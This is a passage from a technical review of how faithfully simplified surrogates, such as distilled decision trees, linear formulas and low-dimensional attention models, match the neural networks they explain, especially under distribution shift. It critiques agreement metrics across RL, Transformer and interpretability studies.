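Friedman and colleagues simplified only these queries and keys. They collected the vectors from 1,000 training sequences and kept only the directions in which the vectors varied most. They left the other weights unchanged, so the simplified model had far more in common with its original than a distilled tree has with its network.

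The simplified model that kept four of the 32 dimensions made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model's predictions often differed. Both did worse on nesting deeper than ten, where the original was right about 75% of the time. At depths 11 and 12, a simplified version with eight dimensions failed in some cases that the original got right.

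The simplified versions clearly distinguished odd depths from even ones but represented the exact depth imprecisely, so they tended to pick a bracket two levels too high or too low. This imprecision rarely changed the answer on familiar patterns.

The result for new patterns is weaker evidence about shift than it first appears, because an ordinary test on fresh data would also have shown that four dimensions were too few. The sequences with familiar patterns were at most 30 symbols long, much shorter than typical training sequences. The researchers also drew fresh sequences from the training distribution. Nearly all of these had new patterns, because there are so many possible patterns, and the results were almost identical to those for long sequences with new patterns. The result for deeper nesting is better evidence about shift, because no training sequence went beyond depth ten.

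A different simplification had the opposite effect. The original model spreads its attention over several earlier positions, and Friedman and colleagues built a version that attends only to the best match. This rule needs no data to fit. The simplified model closely matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. On that set, the original sometimes gave the most weight to the right bracket but gave enough to others to produce a wrong answer.

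Both kinds of departure are failures of fidelity. A reader of the low-dimensional model would expect the network to fail at depths where it succeeds, and might restrict its use unnecessarily. A reader of the model with concentrated attention would expect the network to succeed where it fails, which is more dangerous in a safety review. Comparing accuracies doesn't reliably reveal either error, because two models that are each right 75% of the time could agree on as few as half of the inputs if they never err on the same ones.

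Friedman and colleagues then tested a larger Transformer that predicts the next character of computer code. They trained it on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep and simplified one attention head at a time (each layer has four). In cases the original model got right, the simplified version agreed with it less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.005), although the test compared averages from only three trained models. They found no discernible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, and suggest this is because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

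The gap was small when the model was predicting spaces and Java keywords, and larger when it was predicting closing brackets or names that had appeared earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one head cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. That head seemed to find the earlier occurrence of a name so that the model could copy it, which requires more precision than predicting a keyword from its surroundings.

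Another test used SCAN, a task in which a model turns instructions such as "turn thrice" into a series of commands. The researchers found no discernible gap when longer instructions included a verb the model had seen only on its own, but they found a small but consistent gap when the sequences were longer than in training.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that some gaps might disappear if the simplified model were also fitted to unfamiliar inputs. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features, on a toy network's ordinary inputs. Its reconstruction error rose as they gradually changed the inputs, but stayed nearly flat when they realigned the autoencoder using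 activity from the new inputs. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the general risk the "proxy fidelity problem" and describes it as more pressing as researchers rely more on simplified models.

### A linear surrogate at the extremes of income

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear formulas to networks that predict a number instead of choosing among options. The measure of fidelity was the *linearity score*,

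$$\lambda(f)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))},$$

where $f$ is the network and $g$ is the linear surrogate. This is Burger's skill score with the network's average prediction as the reference, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always giving that average.

The main experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on data from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested them on that range and on the lowest and highest 10%. The table shows root-mean-square errors against the real prices.

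| Income range | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate's fidelity collapsed at the low end of the income range but not at the high end. The network's error barely changed at the low end and rose by almost 80% at the high end, where the surrogate predicted real prices better than the network did. Monitoring the network's accuracy would therefore have been a poor way to detect a loss of fidelity, because it would have flagged the high end and missed the low end.

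Eshbaugh attributes the collapse to highly nonlinear behaviour by the network at low incomes, but the score alone doesn't establish this, because a network that followed a different straight line there would also match the surrogate badly. The score also depends on how much the network's predictions vary, so it can fall even when the surrogate is no further from the network. For example, if the predictions had a variance of 1 in the middle range and a mean squared difference from the surrogate of 0.35, the score would be 0.65. If the variance were only 0.5 at low incomes and the difference stayed the same, the score would fall to 0.30.

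The same effect could hide a growing difference at the high end if the network's predictions vary more there. A report on a surrogate for continuous actions, such as steering angles, should therefore give the absolute difference alongside any relative score.

Two smaller experiments produced one very low score and one high score. In the first, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy values of $x\sin(x)$ for $x$ between −4 and 4. The network explained 98% of the variation in the data, but the surrogate scored −0.01 because the curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. In the second, on medical insurance costs, the surrogate scored 0.92 but explained only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear formula fitted directly to the costs. A surrogate that closely matches its network can therefore predict outcomes less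 accurately than an equally simple model fitted directly to the data.

### A grid over the whole state space

An early experiment on policies tested surrogates far beyond the usual starting states. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a DQN for MountainCar into trees of depth 2 to 9. The state consists of the car's position, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity, between −0.07 and 0.07. Every episode starts with the car at rest between −0.6 and −0.4, which is one ninth of the position range.

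The researchers recorded 1,500 of the network's episodes, balanced the data so that each action was equally common, and fitted the trees to the resulting 167,085 states. They compared each tree with the network on a grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities, which gives equal weight to every part of the state space, including parts the car may never reach.

The experiments tested two kinds of tree. A hard tree compares one variable with a threshold at each node. A soft tree calculates the probability of taking each branch from a weighted sum of all the variables.

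| | Hard trees | Soft trees |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the grid | Rose steadily from depth 2 to depth 9 | Highest at depth 5, lower for deeper trees |
| Return in ordinary episodes | Matched or slightly exceeded the network's from depth 7 | Below the network's at every depth, though within the margin of error at depth 5 |

The network's own average return was −154, so it took about 154 steps to reach the top. Dahlin and colleagues think the deeper soft trees overfitted the network's data. For the hard trees, fitting splits to states the network visited also improved agreement across the whole grid. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that agreement improved in the unvisited parts. The researchers didn't report a separate agreement rate for visited states in this task, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement lay outside them.

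Dahlin and colleagues also ran complete episodes from 400 starting states spread over the state space and compared each tree's returns with the network's. For hard trees, the difference grew slightly with depth, even as agreement on single states improved. This may be partly because the deeper hard trees drove better than the network, and the measure counts an improvement as a difference. They concluded that agreement on the grid predicted ordinary performance better than this comparison did.

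The paper's appendix repeats the analysis for a pole balanced on a cart, with a grid of ten values for each of four variables. For hard trees, agreement and return barely changed with depth, and every tree except the one of depth 3 earned the maximum return. For soft trees, the researchers found no obvious relationship between agreement and return. They suggest that many grid states rarely occur in episodes, because every variable starts within 0.05 of zero while the grid covers cart positions from −2.4 to 2.4 and pole angles from −12° to 12°.

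The grid also covered too narrow a range of velocities. It ran from −0.05 to 0.05, but in the standard version of this task a single push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2, so ordinary play leaves the grid on the first step. A grid that looks exhaustive can combine positions that almost never occur with velocities that last only briefly, and its agreement rate then doesn't measure agreement in ordinary play or under any realistic shift.

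In a third task, a racing game, the state is an image of 96 by 96 pixels, so Dahlin and colleagues could not use a grid. They instead measured agreement on held-out frames, and hard trees of depth 16 or more came close to 100% on each track. This is weak evidence of fidelity because the car always started from the same point. Laps on a track therefore probably looked much alike, and a random split would have put nearly identical frames in the fitting and test data.

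### From these experiments to a particular policy

The experiments show that a surrogate can match the original model on familiar inputs and differ from it on others, and they suggest when this is likely. The gaps were clearest where the original relied on a distinction that mattered little for familiar inputs, such as exact nesting depth, and the surrogate had lost that distinction. Changes that left such distinctions unimportant, such as deeper nesting in Java, had little effect.

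These results don't establish how large the gap would be for a new policy. The 14-point drop for repeated names is a share of predictions, while the fall from 0.65 to 0.289 is a share of variance, so the two can't be averaged or ranked. Each number also depends on the shift the researchers chose. For the climate emulators, even a measured distance between old and new conditions only loosely predicted the loss of accuracy.

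Giving the two models different inputs can also distort such comparisons. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) re-examines earlier findings that readable programs coped with new conditions much better than neural policies did. It finds that some of this advantage came from uncontrolled variables, in particular that the neural policies had received more information than the programs. The Pong tree and a pixel-based network could likewise diverge under a shift because their inputs differ, regardless of the rules they follow.

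A more basic obstacle is that networks trained on the same task can respond to a shift in completely different ways. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to decide whether a string of brackets was valid. In the training data, checking that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal always gave the same answer as checking that the brackets nested properly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind.

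The researchers then tested strings such as `))((`, which have as many opening as closing brackets but in the wrong order. Most networks either accepted nearly all of these strings or rejected most of them. Which rule a network learned depended on its size and training settings, and sometimes on the random seed. A few networks judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified about half of the invalid ones.

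A surrogate that only counts brackets would agree with each of the 270 networks on at least 99% of familiar strings. On the reordered strings, it would almost always agree with the networks that count and almost never with those that check nesting. If the two groups were equally large, the average agreement would be about 50%, even though almost no individual network would have agreement near that level. So measuring the gap on other networks, however carefully, can't replace running the surrogate and the target network on the shifted inputs.

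## What applied studies of distilled policies measured

Five applied studies from 2021 to 2026 don't report how often the surrogate agreed with the network in a changed environment, although anyone who distils a policy has both and can compare them with little extra work. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that switches equipment in an electricity grid. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, distilled agents for 13 Atari games. The other three are the cart-pole study and the two studies of Ms. Pac-Man and other games, one by Qian and Zhao and one by Qian and colleagues. These are case reports, so they don't show how rare such tests are in the field as a whole.

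| Study | States used to measure agreement | How many | Separate from the fitting data? | Changed environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dmitruka and Freivalds | Probably grid states with a heavily loaded line | Not stated | A test set, but no account of the split | No |
| *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* | Recorded cart-pole states | Not stated | Not stated | No |
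| Qian and Zhao | States from ordinary play | 100 episodes | Almost entirely, since the fit used at most 153 states | No |
| Qian and colleagues | Probably states that the network visits | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Sieusahai and Guzdial | Frames from new episodes | 5 episodes per game | Yes | No, only a longer wait at the start |

Farooq and Iqbal report scoring their drone trees on 20,000 held-out state-action pairs. Other work focuses on return. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares networks with their trees by reward. In LunarLander, the tree averaged 233 points and the network 149, which suggests that the two land differently.

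### Top-three agreement in a power grid

Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how equipment connects inside a substation, which reroutes the power. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a PPO network to do this in a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible switching actions. They collected states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, then fitted two surrogates, a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest of 100 much larger trees.

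| Policy | Matches the network's top action | Top-three agreement | Three-week episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 99.9% | 59 of 100 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 93.8% | 59 of 100 |
| Network | | | 37 of 100 |

Dmitruka and Freivalds don't specify whether top-three agreement uses the network's top three actions or the tree's. It could mean that the tree's action is among the network's three most probable. In that case, the two count as agreeing even if the network gives its favourite action a probability of 95% and the tree's action 1%. It could also mean that the network's favourite is among the three most common actions in the tree's leaf. In that case, the leaf narrows the network's choice to three actions, which nearly always include the right one.

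Either version has some value for decision support, one of the uses Dmitruka and Freivalds propose, because an engineer can choose from a shortlist. It has much less value for someone reading the tree as an explanation. A path through the tree gives the conditions for one action, and in 21.7% of the test states the network prefers another. In those states, the path gives reasons for an action the network would not have taken, even if the top-three score is high. The network's choice may be a completely different intervention, since the two most common actions reconfigure different substations.

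The 99.9% would also be more impressive if the network used all 219 actions equally. Two actions dominate the data, so a surrogate could often include both in its top three without using the grid.

Even the 78.3% agreement may come largely from one action. In the part of the tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds show, one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always chooses action 147, which reconfigures substation 8. Their drawing stops after three of the tree's 18 levels, so this "leaf" may branch further down. If it doesn't, and the test states reach it equally often, then a rule that always chooses action 147 agrees with the tree in at least 89.6% of states. That rule would match the network at least 67.9% of the time, and the tree's skill score relative to it would be at most 0.32. The baseline in Dmitruka and Freivalds's simulations was an agent that does nothing, not one that always chooses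 action 147.

The forest is more flexible than the tree, yet it matched the network less often. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the labels are the cause. For each state they recorded three actions drawn at random from the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with three different actions. Recording the network's top action would have removed this noise. The three copies also make it more important that they don't explain how they split the samples into fitting and test data, because a random split would put copies of the same state in both.

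Agreement had no visible effect on performance. The tree and the forest differed by 15 points in agreement but survived for 472,802 and 472,804 steps in total, about 22% longer than the network. One suggested reason they survived longer is that the surrogates always take their preferred action, while the network chooses at random. Late in training, the network's entropy was about 1.40, roughly as random as choosing among four equally likely actions. Running the network with its top action every time would test this explanation. If the network chooses at random in use, a reader who knows its top action still can't be sure what it will do.

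Dmitruka and Freivalds also measured each input's importance by shuffling its values and seeing how much the policy's output changed. The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on which equipment was connected where. They warn that the tree's rules may generalise poorly if the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. Switching changes the flow of power, so connections and loads are related and shuffling can't cleanly separate them. A follow-up could hold the connections fixed, vary demand in the simulator and compare the two policies' actions.

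### Equal success on the cart-pole

In the cart-pole study, the tree matched the network's perfect score even though its pole kept swinging between two angles, because the reward is one point for each step the pole stays up, whether or not it swings. The network made small, smooth corrections, while the tree, which has at most seven levels, switched rapidly between pushing left and right. This would cause extra wear on a real machine, and an engineer who relied on the tree to understand the network would wrongly expect the same wear from the network.

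The researchers compared the two policies' forces on the same recorded states, but they show the result only as a plot and don't give the average error. The states were recorded while the network was in control. When the tree is in control, the pole stays near two tilted positions instead of near the vertical, so the comparison may be poor evidence of how well the policies agree near those positions.

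The size of that tilt is unclear. The researchers report swings of about 0.5 radians (29 degrees) in each direction, but an episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 0.209 radians (12 degrees). The two figures can't both be right, since all 50 test episodes ran to the end. The researchers also call the bounded swings mathematical proof of stability, but 50 successes are weaker evidence than a proof. If the episodes were independent, they support 95% confidence that fewer than about 5.8% of such episodes fail.

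While collecting data, the researchers added random noise to the network's actions, which pushed the pole close to falling, and recorded how the network recovered. They used these recordings to fit the tree rather than to test it, which probably made the tree more robust. They report no separate agreement rate for the recoveries, though they could have measured one by holding back some of the noisy episodes.

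### Agreement in SILVER and ReShap

SILVER is a method that Li, Siddique and Cao introduced for simple tasks with two actions, and Qian and Zhao extended it to Atari games. The extended version starts from each state's SHAP values and works as follows:

1. Group the states by these values, with one group for each action.
2. For every pair of groups, find a state about halfway between them.
3. Ask the network which action it takes in that state.
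4. Fit a tree or a formula to these states and actions.

Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which make 36 pairs, so the surrogates for that game learned from 36 states. RoadRunner has 18 actions and 153 pairs. The agreement rates, which ranged at least from 54.7% to 82.9%, are therefore a fair measure for new states from ordinary play. They are harder to interpret, because an agent that favours one action is easy to match. Qian and Zhao do not compare them with the rate for a rule that always picks the most common action.

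ReShap drops the halfway states and fits the surrogate to every recorded state. Qian and colleagues call this surrogate "behaviorally consistent" with the network because the network supplied all the labels. A surrogate fitted to correct labels can still make errors, and their LunarLander tree disagreed with its DQN network in 22% of states.

Their data also show why agreement rates should be reported with action counts. One of the RoadRunner networks chose a single action in all 278,159 recorded states, like the Ms. Pac-Man network that always took the same action. The tree for each of these two networks has one leaf and agrees with its network perfectly. An average over all the networks would hide these uninformative cases.

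Linear regression failed for a different reason, which more data would not fix. It treats the arbitrary action numbers as quantities and rounds its output to the nearest one. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. A state halfway between "left" and "right" therefore gets "main", which may be the wrong action. The surrogate fitted to the DQN network's actions had a return of −1,471% of the network's.

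Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees to three levels for readability, but the agreement rates and returns they report are for the full trees. The printed trees therefore need their own agreement rate. The drawings partly supply it by giving the share of fitting states at each endpoint in which the network took the named action. For one endpoint in the Ms. Pac-Man tree, this was 75,899 of 76,141 states, or 99.7%. Few studies report such branch-by-branch evidence, and repeating the count on new episodes would properly test whether the agreement holds outside the fitting states.

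### New episodes of the same Atari game

Sieusahai and Guzdial had separated fitting and test episodes five years earlier. Their program converts each frame into a list of objects with their positions and velocities, and a decision tree predicts the network's action from that list. An Atari game normally starts the same way every time, so they varied the start by making the agent wait. They fitted each tree to 25 episodes with waits of 0 to 24 steps and tested it on five episodes with waits of 25 to 29 steps.

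Agreement on the new episodes was at least 95% in ten of the 13 games. It was lowest in Boxing (58.0%) and Demon Attack (67.8%), whose animated figures the program could not represent well. The new episodes were held out, but they used the same rules, opponents and network. The network had also trained with waits of up to 29 steps, so the new episodes resembled those it had trained on.

The new episodes may have largely repeated the old ones. In Space Invaders, agreement was 78.9% when Sieusahai and Guzdial tested the tree on held-out parts of the original 25 episodes, but 99.5% on the five new ones. One possible reason is that a few extra steps of waiting barely change a game without randomness.

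Results from a more random version of the games fit this explanation. In that version, the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of using its new choice, so similar starts soon led to different episodes. Agreement on new episodes of Space Invaders was only 65.3%, and the average over all 13 games was 82%, compared with 92% without the repeats. The lower agreement suggests that the higher figures partly reflect how repetitive the games were, but it doesn't measure the effect of a shift either, because Sieusahai and Guzdial fitted new trees to the random version.

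Another of their experiments came closer to testing unfamiliar states. They checked whether the network relied on the same objects as the surrogate, here an ensemble of 100 trees. In 200 states from one episode, they found the objects that mattered most to the surrogate's prediction. They then replaced those objects' features with values from other states, choosing the replacement that most reduced the surrogate's support for its original action. The network changed its action in 72% of cases on average, ranging from 40.6% in Asterix to 94.6% in Ms. Pac-Man.

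Sieusahai and Guzdial read this as strong alignment between the surrogate and the network. But they counted any change in the network's action, even to one the surrogate would not have chosen. They also report no comparison with edits to unimportant objects, which might have changed the network's action just as often. How often the network changed its action did not closely follow agreement. It did so 86.0% of the time in Boxing, where agreement was lowest, and least often in Asterix, where agreement was 95.7%. Recording whether the two policies chose the same action in each edited state would have given an agreement rate for states outside ordinary play.

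Modified games would provide another test. The Pong experiments with a hidden or frozen opponent changed the environment but compared scores rather than actions. Running the network in the same games and recording the action its tree would have chosen at each step would show whether the tree still described the network.

### Whether readers' trust followed fidelity

Qian and Zhao asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to read a tree, and Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to do so. In both studies, each participant saw four Ms. Pac-Man states, worked out which action the tree would choose, and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

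Neither study can show whether people trust a tree more when it agrees more closely with the network, because all the participants in a study rated the same tree. Testing this requires at least two surrogates with different agreement rates. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method enhances trust, but even a large increase would not show that the trust was warranted. They chose their tree partly because it scored higher than the network, so participants might also have trusted it for playing well.

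A related limitation is that the comprehension test counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's action, regardless of what the network would have done. Someone could answer all four questions correctly and still mispredict the network wherever the tree differed from it. If a tree agrees with its network in 78% of states, a person who reads the tree perfectly would mispredict the network in the other 22% and couldn't tell from the tree which states those were.

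The 2026 study may also have tested the wrong tree. Its four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree it refers to tests feature 13 first. The values fit the 2025 tree. In the second question, for example, feature 12 is 6,893, feature 4 is 765 and feature 2 is 6,188, all below that tree's thresholds of 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695, which leads to action 7. If the participants read the older tree, their trust ratings don't apply to the surrogate whose agreement Qian and colleagues report.

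Sieusahai and Guzdial cite two studies from 2019 in which, by their account, even inaccurate explanations increased users' trust. In one, Madumal and colleagues explained agents with causal models that often fitted the agents' behaviour poorly. Sieusahai and Guzdial therefore advise against using their own method widely before researchers have studied its effect on users, and give the example of doctors trusting a faulty diagnosis.

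Greater trust in a surrogate does not by itself show that people have made a harmful mistake. To test whether an unfaithful surrogate misleads people, researchers could give one group a tree whose agreement with the network is high and another group an equally readable tree whose agreement is low. Both groups would then predict the network's actions, including in states where their tree is wrong, and say how confident they are in each prediction.

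## Tests that look inside the network

Two policies can choose the same actions for different reasons, as the two Pong rules do. Some researchers therefore want a surrogate to match the network's outputs and also to respond as the network does when someone changes an input or one of the network's internal values.

Researchers change a network's internal values (its activations) with *activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention. They run the network in one state, save some of its activations, and insert them while the network runs in another state.

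Suppose the ball and paddle in the toy Pong controller are both at height 5. Both hidden units are at 0, so the controller stays still. With the ball at 9 and the paddle at 3, the first hidden unit is at 6. Copying that 6 into the first run raises the score for moving up from 0 to 6, above the 1 for staying, so the controller moves up. A tree that tests whether the ball is more than 1 above the paddle predicts this result, because changing the test's result from no to yes also makes the tree choose to move up. A surrogate's *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these copying interventions whose results it predicts correctly.

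Transplants can separate features that vary together in ordinary play. If a Pong network stored the ball's height in one set of units and the opponent's in another, a tester who had first found those units could copy only the ball's height from a second frame. The network would then have a pair of heights that almost never occur together on ordinary screens, and its move would show which one it follows.

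### Four levels of fidelity

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when an open language model can help explain a closed one that outsiders can only query. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. The models were not fitted to one another, so the results concern ready-made surrogates rather than distilled ones.

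They define four levels of fidelity. Each score below is a squared correlation, so a score of 1 means that one model's values, once rescaled, perfectly predict the other's.

| Level | What the test compares | Median score on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How strongly each model favours "true" over "false" | 0.718 |
| Attribution | How much that preference changes when a sentence is removed | 0.451 |
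| Mechanistic | How the models' internals respond to the removal, or where their attention goes | 0.843 for the size of the response, 0.201 for its alignment with the answer, 0.904 for attention |
| Cross-level | The surrogate's attention against the target's attributions | 0.002 |

Chlenski and colleagues set no pass mark, so their results don't show how often models pass one level and fail the next, but prediction scored higher than attribution in 360 of 385 comparisons (93.5%) across seven test settings. Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.956 for prediction and 0.826 for attribution. The gap was wider for Qwen 2.5-7B and Qwen 2.5-14B, which scored 0.795 for prediction and 0.561 for attribution. On a harder benchmark, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored 0.838 for prediction, but at most 0.095 for the shifts in their answers when the researchers changed their instructions.

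Noise explains almost none of the gap on BoolQ, since repeated runs of the same models would still allow a score of at least 0.913. Much of the gap comes from how the prediction score works. Two models that usually answer correctly will both favour "true" on one group of questions and "false" on the other, so their predictions correlate highly even if their degrees of confidence are unrelated. On questions whose answer was "true" and that both models answered correctly, the median was 0.214 for prediction and 0.559 for attribution. The results therefore don't establish that models generally agree on answers while disagreeing on reasons. Across the 55 pairs of models, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.94, so choosing stand-ins with the prediction test would give nearly the same selection and take less computation.

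The attention results show more clearly that a strong internal resemblance can have little to do with behaviour. Models attended to much the same sentences, but the researchers could infer almost nothing from one model's attention about the direction in which a sentence would move another model's answer.

Agreement also varied widely between questions. Qwen 2.5-14B and GPT-4o relied most on the same sentence in 82% of the questions where Qwen's answer depended most heavily on a single sentence, and in 47% of the rest. Qwen's confidence did not predict whether the two would match. A tester might likewise be able to use only the tree and some features of the state to identify where the tree's explanation is more reliable.

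For a policy, the attribution level adds less than its name suggests, because an attribution test compares outputs in altered states. Let $g(s)$ be the gap between the network's score for an action and the tree's. If changing the input turns state $s$ into $s'$, the two policies' responses to that change differ by $g(s')-g(s)$. If the gap is at most $\delta$ in both states, the responses differ by at most $2\delta$. The test is valuable because it makes the tester visit the altered states. The other two levels need internal values, and a tree has none that correspond directly to a network's activations.

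### Dead salmon and null models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem, since many return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

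The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate model estimated from data. An explanatory task consists of a distribution of questions about the network, a class of permitted explanations, and a measure of error. For a distilled tree, these could be the distribution of states, all trees up to a certain size, and the disagreement rate. The paper recommends that researchers state all three, report their uncertainty, and test each finding against a *null model*, a system that lacks the property that the explanation attributes to the network.

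The test applies the same method to $B$ null models and counts how many score at least as well as the real network:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{null scores}\ \ge\ \text{real score}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model. Classifiers on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only classifiers on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies, because much of the information is already in the words and survives random processing.

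A tester could run this kind of test on a tree by shuffling the network's recorded actions among the states and fitting a new tree each time. Shuffling changes nothing for the Ms. Pac-Man network that always took the same action, so every tree fitted to shuffled actions would also score 100%. $\hat p$ would then be 1, and the tester would correctly disregard the perfect agreement rate.

A network with random weights is a poor null model here. It might choose one action almost everywhere, and a tree would then match it almost perfectly. The tree would describe that network correctly, but its score could make a faithful tree for a trained network look unimpressive by comparison. Separately trained networks for the same task, as in Stanton and colleagues' control, are a better choice.

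The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail, all of which can affect a distilled tree:

| Failure | How it could affect a tree | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A new sample of states gives a different tree | More data, repeated fits |
| Misspecification | No tree of a readable size matches the network well | A larger tree or better features |
| Non-identifiability | Trees based on the ball and on the opponent fit equally well | States or interventions that separate them |
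| Mismatch between measure and claim | Researchers report a high return as evidence of fidelity | Measuring agreement in the region of use |

Null models mainly help with the last of these, and the paper considers non-identifiability the deepest problem. Its smallest example is a network that copies an input $X$, either 0 or 1, into two units $A$ and $B$ and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only $A$ predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only $B$. The two explanations are equally simple, as are the two Pong rules, so preferring the simpler one can't settle the choice. Forcing $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 shows that the explanation based on $B$ alone is wrong, because it predicts 0 while the network outputs 1.

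The paper also proves that, if some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that do so. This supports testing Pong trees with a frozen opponent as well as in ordinary play. But the two-unit network differs from Pong because no input can make $A$ and $B$ differ. The explanations based on each unit therefore agree about every output the network can produce, so a certificate about actions doesn't need to choose between them.

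### Several mechanisms can pass the same test

Interventions on internal values don't always single out one explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation for each one. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can break XOR into steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately whether each input is the only 1.

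Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the same network, and both had a perfect interchange intervention accuracy of 1. Each algorithm also fitted several different sets of units. When they instead looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, they found many, each with several valid interpretations.

These explanations conflict about the network's internal steps but agree on all four possible inputs. For a network with a large input space, a tester can check only a sample, so explanations with perfect interchange scores on the sampled states may still predict different actions in new ones.

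### The dispute over interpretability illusions

A more specific objection is that a transplant can create the mechanism it seems to find. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3 .$$

In a normal run, the output depends only on the third unit, because the first has no effect on it and the second is always zero. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and transplants values from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The transplant used a difference in the first unit to make the second nonzero, which never happens in a normal run. The researcher might wrongly conclude from the output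 that the first two units carry the input.

They report the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go shopping, and John then hands milk to someone the model has to name. The right answer is "Mary", and the transplants aimed to make the model answer "John". Transplanting along one direction in an intermediate layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, although replacing the whole layer slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output cut the reduction to 13.5%. For a direction in the model's main information channel, the same removal lowered the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

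Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Both sides consider the third unit of the toy network a correct explanation, but when Wu and colleagues apply the removal check to it, only 20% of its effect remains. In the example above, the output would be 1.8 instead of 5. The check can therefore reject a good explanation. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the toy network depend on the choice of coordinates, but argue that this doesn't apply to their real cases.

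Wu and colleagues also point out that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Under the measure used by Makelov and colleagues, a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as an effect of about 50%, even though the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three effects of this size together would change the answer.

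When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, they got nearly the same accuracies, about 4% for the intermediate layer and 70% for the main channel, so the two groups disagree only about what the results mean. The criticism of the removal check is sound, but the original warning is also right that a successful transplant doesn't show how the network normally works. No input to the toy network produces the hidden values 3, 2 and 1, so its output for those values is not evidence of what it would do in any real state.

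### Whether internal evidence widens a certificate

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best case for internal evidence. The researchers predicted whether a language model's answers would be right under unfamiliar conditions. In one task, the model had to decide whether a price lay between two limits, and the unfamiliar prompts used a lira sign instead of a dollar sign.

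One study first located the internal values that a model used to solve familiar prompts. For each new prompt, it copied the corresponding values from the model's run on that prompt into runs on familiar prompts, then checked whether the model gave its answer to the new prompt. If it did, the model was probably still using the mechanism that had worked before. Across five tasks, this test ranked right answers above wrong ones better than earlier methods did, improving AUC-ROC, a standard measure of such ranking, by 13.84% on average.

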